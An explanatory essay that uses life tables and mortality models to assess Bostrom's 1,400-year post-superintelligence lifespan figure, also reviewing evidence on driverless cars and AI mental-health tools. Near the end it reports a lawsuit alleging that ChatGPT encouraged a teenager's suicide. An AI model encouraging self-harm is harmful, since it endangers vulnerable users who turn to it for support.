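# How to Estimate the Years of Life That Advanced AI Might Add

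## How lifespan is measured and how it enters AI risk calculations

Several philosophers and economists have built models that weigh the danger of advanced AI against its medical promise. They represent the danger as a probability that AI kills everyone, and the promise as extra years of life from cures for disease or treatments for ageing itself. From these they calculate an acceptable-risk threshold, the highest chance of AI killing everyone at which a launch still raises the total that the model maximises (often years of life). The threshold depends partly on the number of extra years assumed, and published figures for lifespan after a successful launch range from 150 to 1,400 years.

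The highest of these comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with never launching it. On Bostrom's numbers, a launch increases the average remaining life of people alive today unless the chance that it kills them all exceeds about 97%. That threshold is calculated from two lifespans, 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill them, so it depends heavily on how lifespan is defined and calculated.

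### Death rates, survival curves and life tables

Demographers start from the death rate, also called the hazard: the chance per year of dying for someone still alive, at a given age and time. Call it h(x) at age x. Now follow a large group of people from birth, and let S(x) be the share still alive at age x. Deaths come only from survivors, so S falls at a speed of h(x) times S(x). Solving that equation gives

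S(x) = exp(−H(x)), where H(x) is the sum (strictly, the integral) of the death rates from birth to age x.

Plotted against age, S is the survival curve. It starts at 1 and sinks towards 0, steeply wherever the death rate is high.

Life expectancy is the area under the survival curve, S. If each person's life is drawn as a horizontal bar whose length is their age at death, and the bars are stacked, their total length is the number of years the group lives. Counting the bars that reach each age and adding up the counts gives the same total. Dividing each count by the number of people gives S, so the area under S is the total years lived divided by the number of people, which is the average lifespan.

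Demographers do this sum in a life table, which follows 100,000 imaginary newborns through life at a fixed set of death rates. The table below condenses the US life table for 2024 from single years of age into 20-year steps (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, *United States Life Tables, 2024*, 2026).

| Age | Alive at start of interval | Deaths in interval | Share of survivors who die | Years lived in interval | Years lived from this age on | Remaining life expectancy |
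|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 100,000 | 1,050 | 1.1% | 1,985,315 | 7,897,103 | 79.0 |
| 20–40 | 98,950 | 2,522 | 2.5% | 1,958,204 | 5,911,788 | 59.7 |
| 40–60 | 96,428 | 7,833 | 8.1% | 1,867,009 | 3,953,584 | 41.0 |
| 60–80 | 88,595 | 29,598 | 33.4% | 1,534,255 | 2,086,575 | 23.6 |
| 80–100 | 58,997 | 56,881 | 96.4% | 547,611 | 552,320 | 9.4 |
| 100+ | 2,116 | 2,116 | 100% | 4,709 | 4,709 | 2.2 |

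In the row for ages 60 to 80, 88,595 of the original 100,000 people reach their 60th birthday, and 29,598 of those die before their 80th. From 60 onwards, the 88,595 live a total of 2,086,575 years, an average of 23.6 each. This average is their remaining life expectancy, the average number of further years for people who have reached a given age. To count the years lived within a single year of age, Bell and Miller, in *Life Tables for the United States Social Security Area 1900-2100*, count a full year for everyone who survives the year and half a year for everyone who dies. Infants need a separate correction because their deaths cluster soon after birth. Even with the 20-year steps above, and the same 4,709 years added for people over 100, this method gives a life expectancy at birth of 78.9, close to the 79.0 from the full table.

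Each year a person survives reduces their remaining life expectancy by less than a year. A newborn can expect to live 79.0 years, but someone who has reached 80 can expect to live to 89.4, because the average at birth includes people who die before 80. This matters for AI risk calculations because they count the remaining years of people of all ages who are already alive.

### A constant death rate and the Gompertz law

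A life table needs a death rate for every age, and nobody has those for a world after superintelligence. Bell and Miller remark that actuaries came to rely less on formulas for mortality as their data improved. Models of AI go the other way, back to formulas, and the simplest one gives everybody the same death rate h at every age. This is the constant death rate model. The sum of the death rates up to age x is then h·x, the survival curve is S(x) = exp(−hx), and the area under it is

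life expectancy = 1/h.

A constant death rate of 2.5% a year means a life expectancy of 1/0.025 = 40 years. This is like rolling a 40-sided die once a year and dying when a particular face comes up, which takes 40 rolls on average. Someone who has survived 80 rolls still has an average of 40 to come, so remaining life expectancy is the same at every age.

Real death rates look nothing like this. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz told the Royal Society in 1825 that over much of adult life they climb exponentially with age, a finding that, as Kirkwood recounts in *Deciphering death* (2015), helped to shape the pricing of life insurance and annuities. The Gompertz law is

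h(x) = a·exp(bx),

where a sets the overall level and b is the speed of the rise. The death rate doubles every ln 2/b years. In rich countries b is near 0.095, which makes the doubling time 0.693/0.095, or 7.3 years.

That value of b is rounded, and estimates vary with the ages and data used. The US table for 2024 implies an average slope of about 0.094 between ages 60 and 90, but about 0.084 if the range starts at age 40. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2023 implies roughly 0.091 for men and 0.100 for women between ages 60 and 90. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* (2025) gives 0.085 for US men in the 2010s. These slopes correspond to doubling times of about seven to a little over eight years. Sorci and Faivre (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death*, describe the rise in deaths from all causes as fairly constant across human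 populations. In their data for 12 high-income countries in 2020, deaths from heart and circulatory disease and deaths from cancer each rose by about 10% per year of age.

The law also has known limits at both ends of life. It misses deaths in infancy and understates deaths among young adults, many of which have little to do with ageing. A common fix is the Gompertz–Makeham model, h(x) = c + a·exp(bx), which *Male mortality rates mirror mortality rates of older females* fits to national data from age 30 upwards. The constant c represents mortality that does not depend on age. At older ages, demographers have long reported that the rise in mortality slows after about 80, though the title of one paper, *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, suggests another explanation. The dispute hardly matters for present-day life expectancy, because the years Americans live beyond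 100 total only 4,709 per 100,000 births, or about 17 days per person.

The illustrative calculation in the next table shows how much the choice of formula matters when life expectancy at birth is 79 years in every case. It compares a constant death rate of 1/79, a Gompertz curve (b = 0.095, and a chosen to fit, at about 0.00003), and the actual US death rates of 2024.

| Age at death | Constant death rate | Gompertz law | Actual US rates, 2024 |
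|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 22.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 20–40 | 17.4% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 40–60 | 13.5% | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| 60–80 | 10.5% | 37.3% | 29.6% |
| 80–100 | 8.1% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| Over 100 | 28.2% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

The Gompertz column is fairly close to the actual one, considering that the model has only two parameters. The constant column is much less realistic, with more than a fifth of people dying before 20 and more than a quarter living past 100. Half are dead by 55, compared with 83 at the actual rates. Actual deaths are also more concentrated, with about half occurring between 72 and 90, and the most common age at death is 88.

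The difference matters most when a model asks how long to wait. Someone aged 40 in the US has 41.0 years left on average, almost exactly the 40 years that Bostrom assumes. According to the life table, 2.8% of these 40-year-olds die within ten years. With a constant death rate of 1/40, the figure is 1 − exp(−10/40), or 22%. So a model can have the average right and still be out by a factor of eight on how many people a ten-year delay would cost. (A whole population includes old people as well, so the error for everyone together is a separate calculation.)

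### Period and cohort life expectancy

The calculations so far have used death rates that vary with age but not over time. The 79.0 years in the US table is a period life expectancy, which is the average lifespan people would have if the death rates of one calendar year applied throughout their lives. Cohort life expectancy is the average lifespan of people born in the same year, using the death rate for each age in the year they reach it. For someone who turned 65 in 2020, the period method uses the 2020 death rates for ages 65, 66, 67 and so on, while the cohort method uses the 2020 rate for age 65, the 2021 rate for age 66 and the 2022 rate for age 67. The two methods give the same result only if death rates don't change over time.

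Suppose death rates at every age fall by 1.1% a year. A woman aged 26 in 2026 will be 86 in 2086, when the death rate for 86-year-olds will be about half what it is now (0.989⁶⁰ = 0.515). A period table leaves out this decline. The UK's Office for National Statistics makes nearly the same assumption in its May 2026 projections, in which yearly improvements settle at 1.1% in the long run for ages up to 90. It projects that a woman of 26 will live a further 58.0 years on the period measure and 62.6 on the cohort measure. For girls born in the UK in 2024, the two figures are 83.3 and 90.2 years, and for boys they are 79.4 and 86.9.

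The higher figures are usually the better guide to how long people will live, but they depend on a forecast. If improvements settle at 0.5% a year instead, the cohort figure for those girls drops to 87.1, and at 1.9% it rises to 94.0. In a 2023 article, the Office for National Statistics put the gap between the two measures at around 8 to 10 years for people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000, so the present gap is not unusual.

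Any lifespan estimate for people who live through a successful AI launch is a cohort figure, because it assumes that death rates fall during their lives. Comparing it with a period figure for life without AI, which assumes that death rates stay fixed, would credit AI with medical progress that would have happened anyway.

### The simplest risk-benefit rule

With life expectancy in hand, the basic calculation takes two lines. Let L0 be the average number of years that people now alive have left without advanced AI, and L1 the number they have left after a successful launch. Let p be the chance that a launch kills everyone at once. Never launching gives L0 years. Launching gives L1 years with probability 1 − p and none otherwise, so it raises expected life when

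(1 − p)·L1 > L0, which is the same as p < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom's L0 is 40 years, a rounded figure for the remaining life expectancy of the average person alive today. His L1 is 1,400 years, the life expectancy of people who permanently keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. A launch raises life expectancy if its chance of success is above 40/1,400, or 1/35, so the threshold for the risk of failure is 1 − 1/35, about 97%.

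Bostrom also writes the rule in terms of death rates, where m0 is the annual death rate before AI and m1 is the rate after a successful launch. If both rates are constant, L0 is 1/m0, L1 is 1/m1, and the threshold becomes 1 − m1/m0. The version with L0 and L1 is more general because it depends only on the two averages, whatever the shape of the survival curve. The version with m0 and m1 requires constant death rates. Bostrom keeps that assumption when calculating when to launch, where the shape of the curve does matter. Bostrom also allows a year after AI to be worth more than a year before it. If it is worth twice as much, the effect on the threshold is the same as doubling L1.

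The threshold changes less with L1 when L1 is large. Halving Bostrom's 1,400 years to 700 lowers it only from 97% to 94%. If AI adds 20 years, so that L1 is 60, Bostrom's figure is 33%, and if it adds 10, the same arithmetic gives 20%. An estimate in the high hundreds can therefore be badly wrong without changing the conclusion much, but estimating a gain of a decade or two requires careful demography.

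The rule counts only people now alive, an approach Bostrom calls person-affecting. It also values every year equally, however many a person has already lived. Bostrom states the result more confidently in the working paper version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he calls it "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, than in the forum version, where he calls this "plausible".

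Behind L0 and L1 stand several demographic inputs, and the published lifespans differ mainly in how they set them:

- the post-AI death rate, and whether it really stays flat as people get older;
- which causes of death AI removes, and how far it can reduce external causes (accidents, poisoning, suicide, homicide and war) as well as disease;
- the baseline: how long people of today's mix of ages would live without advanced AI, and whether that figure allows for death rates that are already falling;
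- what happens to the Gompertz rise, since a treatment might lower death rates at every age, slow the climb, stop it, or make old people biologically younger;
- how soon after a launch the death rate falls, and how many people die in the meantime;
- the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a model reduces the value of later years of life, which decides how much the distant centuries count at all.

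## Bostrom's 1,400 years: keeping the death rate of a 20-year-old

The 1,400-year figure comes from a footnote in Bostrom's working paper. The footnote gives a death rate of roughly 0.05–0.08% a year for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries. Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone at 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or 1,429 years, rounded to 1,400.

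On this assumption, a 90-year-old alive at the launch can expect to live another 1,400 years, the same as a newborn. But nearly 14% of 90-year-old Americans now die each year, about 200 times the rate in the footnote. So the figure applies to old people only if treatments make them biologically young again. A drug that only stopped further ageing would leave the 90-year-old with a nearly 14% chance of dying each year.

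Bostrom calls the estimate conservative. A superintelligence could also lengthen lives by preventing many deaths that have little to do with ageing, such as those from infections, accidents and suicidal depression. He also leaves out more radical ways to extend life, like mind uploading with backup copies. He is less cautious in assuming that everyone gets the treatment at launch and that a death rate from today's rich countries holds for well over a thousand years.

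In the comments on the forum version, a reader objected that the number looked arbitrary and that a million or a billion years would have done as well. Bostrom replied that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", only to illustrate that life expectancy goes up even at quite high levels of AI risk. He added that in his fuller models an immediate launch isn't best in every ordinary case, even if people would live for a billion years. His reply is compatible with the footnote, because the 0.07% is a realistic death rate but the choice of a 20-year-old as the benchmark is arbitrary. He gives no reason why medicine would not lower the death rate further.

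### The death rate in current life tables

The footnote cites Arias, Xu and colleagues (2024), *U.S. State Life Tables, 2021*, for the death rate. This is an awkward source for a national figure because it covers each state separately. Its worked example is men in Massachusetts, who had a 0.0756% chance of dying between their 20th and 21st birthdays. At that rate they would live 1,320 years on average. But Massachusetts had the second-highest life expectancy of any state, so its young men are a favourable sample.

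The national table for 2024, which Arias and colleagues published after Bostrom's paper, is a better check. It gives a death rate of 0.0714% at age 20, and the inverse of that is almost exactly 1,400 years. The agreement is partly luck, because the rate rises with each year of age and reaches 0.0915% at 24, which would give only 1,090 years. Of every 100,000 people born, 98,950 reach 20 and 98,541 reach 25, so the average rate over those five years is ln(98,950/98,541)/5, or 0.083%, slightly above the top of the range in the footnote.

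The next table repeats this illustrative calculation for men and women in the US and the UK. The UK rates come from the Office for National Statistics' *National Life Tables, United Kingdom*, and the UK row for both sexes assumes equal numbers of men and women.

| Population | Average death rate, ages 20–24 | Life expectancy if it never rose |
|---|---|---|
| UK women, 2021–23 | 0.0235% | 4,250 years |
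| UK, both sexes, 2021–23 | 0.0382% | 2,620 years |
| US women, 2024 | 0.0442% | 2,260 years |
| UK men, 2021–23 | 0.0528% | 1,890 years |
| Bostrom's assumption | 0.07% | 1,430 years |
| US, both sexes, 2024 | 0.0828% | 1,210 years |
| US men, 2024 | 0.1196% | 840 years |

(The UK has a newer edition. The Office for National Statistics' *National life tables* for 2022 to 2024 put male life expectancy at birth at 79.1 years, against 78.8 for 2021 to 2023, so mortality overall changed little between the two.)

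Young adults in the UK die at less than half the American rate, although Bostrom says in a footnote that other developed countries have similar figures to the US. Sex matters about as much as country. A young American man is 2.7 times as likely to die in a given year as a young American woman, and in the UK the ratio is 2.2. Of the six populations in the table, only UK men have an average rate inside the range of 0.05–0.08%. Still, 0.07% lies between the two national averages, so it is a reasonable round number for a calculation that isn't meant to be precise. It is conservative for the UK, where the tables give nearly twice as many years, but not for the US, where the average rate for ages 20 to 24 gives fewer.

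### What "healthy" removes

The footnote describes healthy people, whereas a life table counts everyone, including 20-year-olds with leukaemia or a congenital heart defect. Excluding sick people lowers the death rate only to a limited extent, because most deaths at this age have external causes, as Bostrom notes. To lower the US average from 0.083% to 0.07%, excluding them would have to remove about 15% of deaths, which seems plausible. Reaching 0.05%, the bottom of his range, would require removing 40%. For US men alone, even reaching 0.07% would require removing 41%.

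The death rate also depends on who counts as healthy. Life tables by cause list overdoses and suicides as external causes, although many of the people who die in these ways have an addiction or depression. If "healthy" excludes these people, the rate falls a good deal further. But then the 0.07% would already leave out most suicides, so Bostrom couldn't also cite fewer suicides as a reason to call the figure conservative. If "healthy" only means free of physical disease, his argument works as he states it.

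### Why small changes move the figure by centuries

The death rates in the footnote range from 0.05% to 0.08% a year. Life expectancy is 2,000 years at the lower rate and 1,250 at the higher one, so three more deaths a year among 10,000 people shorten it by 750 years.

The same difference would hardly change life expectancy in a present-day life table. Suppose the death rate at every age in the US were 0.03 percentage points higher. Life expectancy would fall by roughly the extra rate multiplied by the area under x·S(x), where S(x) is the survival curve. For the 2024 table this area is about 3,260, so Americans would lose about 0.0003 × 3,260 = 0.98 years. In a population that doesn't age, small risks cause all the deaths. In today's population, old age kills nearly everyone within a century, so a small additional risk has little time to add up.

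The formula L = 1/h also becomes more sensitive as the death rate falls. Lowering the rate from 0.08% to 0.07% adds about 180 years, but lowering it from 0.02% to 0.01% adds 5,000. At such low rates, even the random variation in a national life table matters. The Office for National Statistics gives UK women a death rate of 0.0216% at age 22, which implies 4,630 years, and 0.0248% at age 23, which implies 4,030. The difference between the two rates is probably random.

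Rare disasters raise a similar problem. A table based on one to three years of data will usually miss an event that happens once a century. Suppose, for illustration, that a war or pandemic kills 1% of the population once every hundred years. That adds an average of 0.01% a year, which raises the annual death rate from 0.07% to 0.08% and shortens life expectancy from 1,430 years to 1,250. If each disaster kills 5%, the rate rises to 0.12% and life expectancy falls to 830 years. Someone who lives for a thousand years goes through ten such disasters on average, so an estimate of life expectancy has to account for how often they happen.

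### Earlier versions of the calculation

The economist Bryan Caplan did this calculation in a 2009 blog post for Econlib, long before anyone applied it to superintelligence. He started from the death rate of American children aged 5 to 14, which was 16.3 per 100,000 in 2005. If children kept that rate for ever, their average lifespan would be 1/0.000163, or 6,135 years. In the 2024 US table, 99,344 of every 100,000 newborns reach 5 and 99,202 reach 15. That is an average death rate of 14.3 per 100,000 a year, which gives an average lifespan of about 6,990 years.

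Caplan found this encouraging. In his view, scientists who want to extend life to thousands of years only need to preserve the safety that people already have for one decade of their lives, not outdo evolution. But a child's safety is only partly biological. Children also don't drive or work on building sites, and adults keep an eye on them. Between the ages of 10 and 20, the annual death rate of American boys rises from 0.0092% to 0.1028%, a factor of 11, while for girls it rises by a factor of less than 4. Their bodies aren't wearing out at that age, and the rise comes mostly from changes in how they live. Medicine that gave every adult a ten-year-old's body would therefore not make them as safe as a ten-year-old. The 1,400-year figure similarly assumes both that everyone has a 20-year-old's body and that they go on living as dangerously as 20-year-olds do.

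Other versions count only deaths from accidents. According to Discover's *If You Never Aged, How Long Would You Live?*, American adults have a 1-in-1,743 chance of dying in an accident each year, so a person who could die only in an accident would live 1,743 years on average. A nine-year-old's chance is about 1 in 10,000, which gives 10,000 years. Counting only accidents is more generous than Bostrom's assumption, because it excludes all disease, suicide and homicide. The adult figure is still close to his, because the accident rate for all adults (0.057%) isn't far below the total death rate for young adults.

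All these figures use the same formula. They range from 1,400 to 10,000 years because they differ in whose death rate they keep and which deaths they include, and none of them is evidence about what medicine can achieve.

### The spread of lifespans around the mean

Econlib's post also gives a median. Half of Caplan's permanent children would be dead after 4,252 years, nearly 1,900 years less than the mean, because a minority of very long lives pulls the mean up. With a constant death rate, the median is always 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the mean.

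With a mean of 1,400 years, a share p of people will have died after −1,400 × ln(1 − p) years. This gives the following illustrative timetable.

| Share of people who have died | Years after launch |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 148 |
| 25% | 403 |
| 50% | 970 |
| 63% | 1,400 |
| 95% | 4,194 |
| 99% | 6,447 |

A tenth of the population would die within 150 years of launch. The middle half of deaths would fall between 403 and 1,941 years after launch, whereas about half of all deaths in the US today fall within an 18-year span of ages. The longest-lived tenth would account for a third of all the years lived after launch, and the shortest-lived half for only 15%.

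About 37% of people outlive the mean, and they live an average of 1,400 years beyond it. The demographer James Vaupel makes the same point in Discover using a life expectancy of 10,000 years, with which 37% of people would live to an average age of 20,000.

At a death rate of 0.07% a year, 5.6 million people in a world of eight billion would still die annually. That is about a tenth of the present number, which Bostrom puts at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year.

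The mean is still the right number for Bostrom's go/no-go rule, which counts every year equally. The median of 970 years is a better estimate of how long one person would probably live, and someone who cares little about the very distant future will value the prospect at much less than 1,400 years.

### When people face different risks

So far, the calculation has used the same death rate for everyone. In real populations, death rates differ between people, as the tables by sex show, and these differences change the average lifespan even if the average death rate stays the same.

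Suppose half of the population dies at 0.02% a year and the other half at 0.12%. The average rate is 0.07%, and a demographer who saw only this average would calculate a mean lifespan of 1,429 years. But the safer half lives 5,000 years on average and the other half 833, so the true mean is 2,917 years, about twice as long. At a constant death rate h, the mean lifespan is 1/h, which rises faster and faster as h falls, so the safer half gains many more years from its low rate than the other half loses from its high one. In general, the mean of 1/h is greater than 1 divided by the mean of h whenever the rates differ, by Jensen's inequality.

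The effect grows over time. In the first year, 0.07% of the population in this example dies. After a thousand years, 82% of the safer half are still alive but only 30% of the other half, so the survivors' annual death rate has dropped to 0.047%, although no individual has become safer. Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard described this process in 1979 with a model in which each person has a fixed "frailty" that multiplies the standard death rate. Frail people tend to die first, so the survivors are healthier on average than the original population was.

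Their model lets frailty vary continuously, following a gamma distribution (a lopsided bell curve with no negative values). For a constant death rate, it gives a simple result:

mean lifespan = 1/(h̄·(1 − σ²)),

where h̄ is the average death rate at the start and σ is the standard deviation of individual rates divided by their average. With h̄ at 0.07% and σ² at 0.5, the mean is 2,857 years. As σ² approaches 1, it grows without limit, because a few people have death rates so close to zero that they practically never die. The median is much steadier. It is 990 years when everyone has the same rate, 1,183 when σ² is 0.5 and 1,429 when σ² is 1. So the statistic that the go/no-go rule relies on depends heavily on how many extremely safe people there are, which nobody can measure.

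The actual differences between groups in the US are large. The 2024 tables from Arias and colleagues give the number of survivors at 20 and 25 for several groups, and the next table shows the lifespans these numbers imply, calculated as before. All groups except the Hispanic one exclude Hispanic people.

| US group, 2024 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2,030 years | 4,820 years |
| White | 1,030 years | 2,540 years |
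| Hispanic | 880 years | 2,360 years |
| Black | 420 years | 1,250 years |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 330 years | 640 years |

The highest figure is nearly 15 times the lowest. The overall US death rate for ages 20 to 24 gives 1,210 years, but just calculating separate figures for men and women and averaging them gives about 1,550, or 28% more.

This holds only if the differences in risk last. A person with 1,400 years to live might be a soldier for 20 of them and a librarian for the next 200. They might leave a dangerous city, or their poor country might become rich. If everyone moves between high and low risk often enough, each person's death rate averages out at 0.07% and the mean lifespan returns to 1,429 years. Some differences, such as temperament, may persist for centuries, but those that come from poverty or a dangerous neighbourhood seem less likely to, especially in a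 world with a benevolent superintelligence. The true correction is probably between no change and a doubling of the 1,400 years.

Unequal access to treatment could matter far more, and it works in the opposite direction. One reader of Bostrom's forum version asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the 1,400 years. An extra 1,360 years for each of them would raise the average across eight billion people by 0.0005 years, or about four and a half hours.

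### Whether longer lives would make people more careful

Someone who dies in an accident at 30 now loses several decades of life. If people stood to lose more than a thousand years, they might stop riding motorcycles, and the death rate would fall below that of today's 20-year-olds. Discover suggests this in passing, saying that avoiding work and driving would probably help people keep the low accident rate of a nine-year-old.

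People who expect to live longer have more reason to avoid risks. For someone with 40 years left, an activity with a 1-in-10,000 chance of death shortens life by an average of 40/10,000 of a year, or about a day and a half. For someone with 1,400 years left, the average loss is 51 days. Many people would accept the first loss for a skydive but not the second. Greater caution would then lengthen life expectancy, which would increase the expected loss from each risk again.

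That argument assumes that people value distant years as much as near ones, and they probably don't. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once, which suggests that they value extra years less the more they already have. Discounting has a similar effect. If a person discounts later years by 3% a year, the medium rate in his paper, a life with a constant death rate h is worth as much as 1/(h + 0.03) undiscounted years. That is 18 years at a death rate of 2.5%, which corresponds to a 40-year life, and 33 years at 0.07%, which corresponds to 1,400. This person would therefore have only 1.8 times as much to lose with a life 35 times as long.

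Present behaviour doesn't suggest that people become careful in proportion to the years they have left either. A 20-year-old American man has 57 years left on average, more than he will have at any later age. Yet his annual chance of dying rises over the next few years, from 0.103% at 20 to 0.132% at 24, largely through external causes. Women of 20 have only about five more years left than men of that age, but they die at little more than a third of the rate. Age, sex and circumstances evidently affect the risk of death more than the number of years at stake does. People might behave differently after two centuries of practice, but no population exists in which to test this. Caution also does nothing about risks that other people impose.

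People can have a very low death rate without being extremely cautious. Young women in the UK travel, work and go out, and according to the tables only 0.0235% of them die each year. If everyone kept that death rate forever, average life expectancy would be three times Bostrom's 1,400 years.

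## What kills 20-year-olds and how much of it AI could prevent

At a death rate of 0.07% a year, 70 in every 100,000 people die annually. If people no longer aged, these deaths would limit the average lifespan to about 1,400 years, and the more of them AI prevented, the higher that average would be. Most are caused by crashes, drugs, suicide and violence, so medicine alone can't do much about them.

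### The causes of death today

*Deaths* (Tejada-Vera, Bastian and Curtin, 2025) breaks down the 20,934 deaths of Americans aged 20 to 24 in 2023. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has two newer tables, *10 Leading Causes of Death, United States, 2024* and *10 Leading Causes of Injury Deaths, United States, 2024*. They cover the wider age group of 15 to 24 but separate road crashes from poisoning.

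| Cause | Share of US deaths, ages 20–24, 2023 | Share of US deaths, ages 15–24, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 43.9% | 39.1% |
| – road crashes | not separated | 22.5% |
| – poisoning (mostly overdoses) | not separated | 11.4% |
| – other accidents | not separated | 5.2% |
| Suicide | 18.1% | 19.7% |
| Homicide | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| Cancer | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Heart disease | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| All other causes | 16.8% | 17.8% |

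Accidents, suicide and homicide account for about three-quarters of deaths in both columns. Guns, used in 92% of the homicides and 56% of the suicides, kill more people aged 15 to 24 than road crashes do. Overdoses probably account for a larger share of deaths at ages 20 to 24 than the right-hand column shows, because they become more common with age. Among Americans aged 25 to 34, accidental poisoning kills nearly twice as many people as traffic crashes do.

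These rates can change quickly. From 2023 to 2024, deaths at ages 15 to 24 fell by 11%. Accidental deaths and homicides each fell by 17%, while suicides hardly changed. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, report a further drop in 2025, from 66.9 deaths per 100,000 to a provisional 61.6. At ages 20 to 24, ordinary changes in accidents and violence lowered the death rate from 0.096% in 2023 to about 0.083% in 2024, which raises the implied lifespan by 170 years, from 1,040 to 1,210.

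Young adults die more often outside rich countries, and for different reasons. *Global, regional, and national levels and trends in older child, adolescent* (You, Hug and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a 20-year-old dies before turning 25. The right-hand column of the next table converts the paper's estimates for 2024 into lifespans at a constant death rate.

| Region | Deaths before 25 per 1,000 people aged 20 | Implied lifespan |
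|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 1.8 | 2,780 years |
| East Asia and Pacific | 3.5 | 1,430 years |
| North America | 4.3 | 1,160 years |
| South Asia | 5.3 | 940 years |
| World | 6.1 | 820 years |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 7.2 | 690 years |
| West and Central Africa | 11.6 | 430 years |

Some of these estimates are rough. The uncertainty interval for East Asia and the Pacific runs from 2.3 to 7.5 deaths, which implies a life expectancy anywhere from about 2,170 years down to 660. Still, Bostrom's 0.07% is clearly below the world average of 0.12%. Since he applies it to everyone alive, his estimate of 1,400 years implicitly includes the assumption that AI stops ageing and also makes young adults everywhere about as safe as those in rich countries.

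No single cause dominates worldwide. Of the 2.1 million people aged 5 to 24 who died in 2024, 8% died in road crashes, 7% of malaria and 6% of cancer, according to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026). UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* lists the leading cause of death at ages 15 to 19 as self-harm for girls and road crashes for boys. *Global patterns of mortality in young people*, which used 2004 data for ages 10 to 24, attributed 15% of female deaths to pregnancy and childbirth, and 11% of all deaths to HIV and tuberculosis. In the US, pregnancy and childbirth caused only 112 deaths at ages 20 to 24 in 2023, or 0.5% of the total.

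Disease also causes a larger share of deaths where violence and accidents are rarer. In the Middle East and North Africa, non-infectious diseases cause 47% of deaths among women aged 20 to 24, according to *Burden of non-communicable diseases among adolescents and young adults aged 10–24 years*.

### Road crashes and driverless cars

The best evidence that AI prevents deaths comes from driverless cars. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compares human drivers with taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, over 56.7 million miles that the taxis drove with nobody behind the wheel. The human crash rates are estimates based on police reports and state data on miles driven. According to eWeek's article *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a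 suspected serious injury and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians.

An outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found in July 2026 that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. Some of that variation may come from differences in which crashes the police record.

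The most serious crashes are the rarest, so their numbers are the least certain. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a difference of 45 crashes (EVwire's *Waymo safety update 220 million miles 94 percent fewer crashes*). That works out to about three such crashes for Waymo and 48 for human drivers, so a few more Waymo crashes would noticeably change the percentage.

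Deaths alone are even harder to compare. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, and 41,241 people died in traffic in 2024, or about one death per 80 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 220 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. The average also includes country roads, where crashes tend to be deadlier and Waymo has little experience.

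The human benchmark is easier to beat than it may seem, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would beat it too. But this hardly weakens the case that driverless cars would prevent deaths, since they would replace bad drivers as well as good ones. Young adults might gain more than average, because they crash more often than older drivers.

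Where Waymo drives matters more, because human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 0.10 in Phoenix, by Waymo's figures. A result from one city may not apply to another, let alone to Lagos or rural Montana. An 80% cut in road deaths seems plausible if nearly all cars drive themselves, but it is an extrapolation from injury crashes in a few US cities.

### Overdose, suicide and violence

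AI might prevent overdose deaths through better addiction treatments or an antidote that works for weeks, but these benefits are mostly still hypothetical. Meanwhile, accidental deaths at all ages in the US, of which overdoses are the largest group, fell from 222,698 in 2023 to a provisional 184,265 in 2025. An estimate of how many overdose deaths AI could prevent should exclude any decline that would have happened without it.

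Trials of AI for suicide prevention have measured only outcomes that come well before a death. *Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh et al., 2025) reports a trial at Vanderbilt University of a model that estimates suicide risk from patients' records. Doctors carried out a risk assessment in 42% of cases when an alert interrupted them, compared with 4% when the warning appeared only in the patient's chart. The trial covered 7,732 visits, which was too few to show whether the alerts save lives. At the suicide rate of Americans in their early twenties, a group of 7,732 people would have about one suicide a year.

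*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a therapy chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had improved more among its users than among people on a waiting list. This is encouraging because depression is a major risk factor for suicide. But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, and staff supervised the conversations, which doesn't happen with an ordinary chatbot.

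There is also evidence of possible harm. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A lawsuit can't establish how often this happens, or how often a chatbot talks someone out of suicide. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is more than a million people. Even a small effect on their risk of suicide, in either direction, could outweigh everything that trials have measured so far. Neither trial gives a basis for estimating what percentage of suicides AI would prevent.

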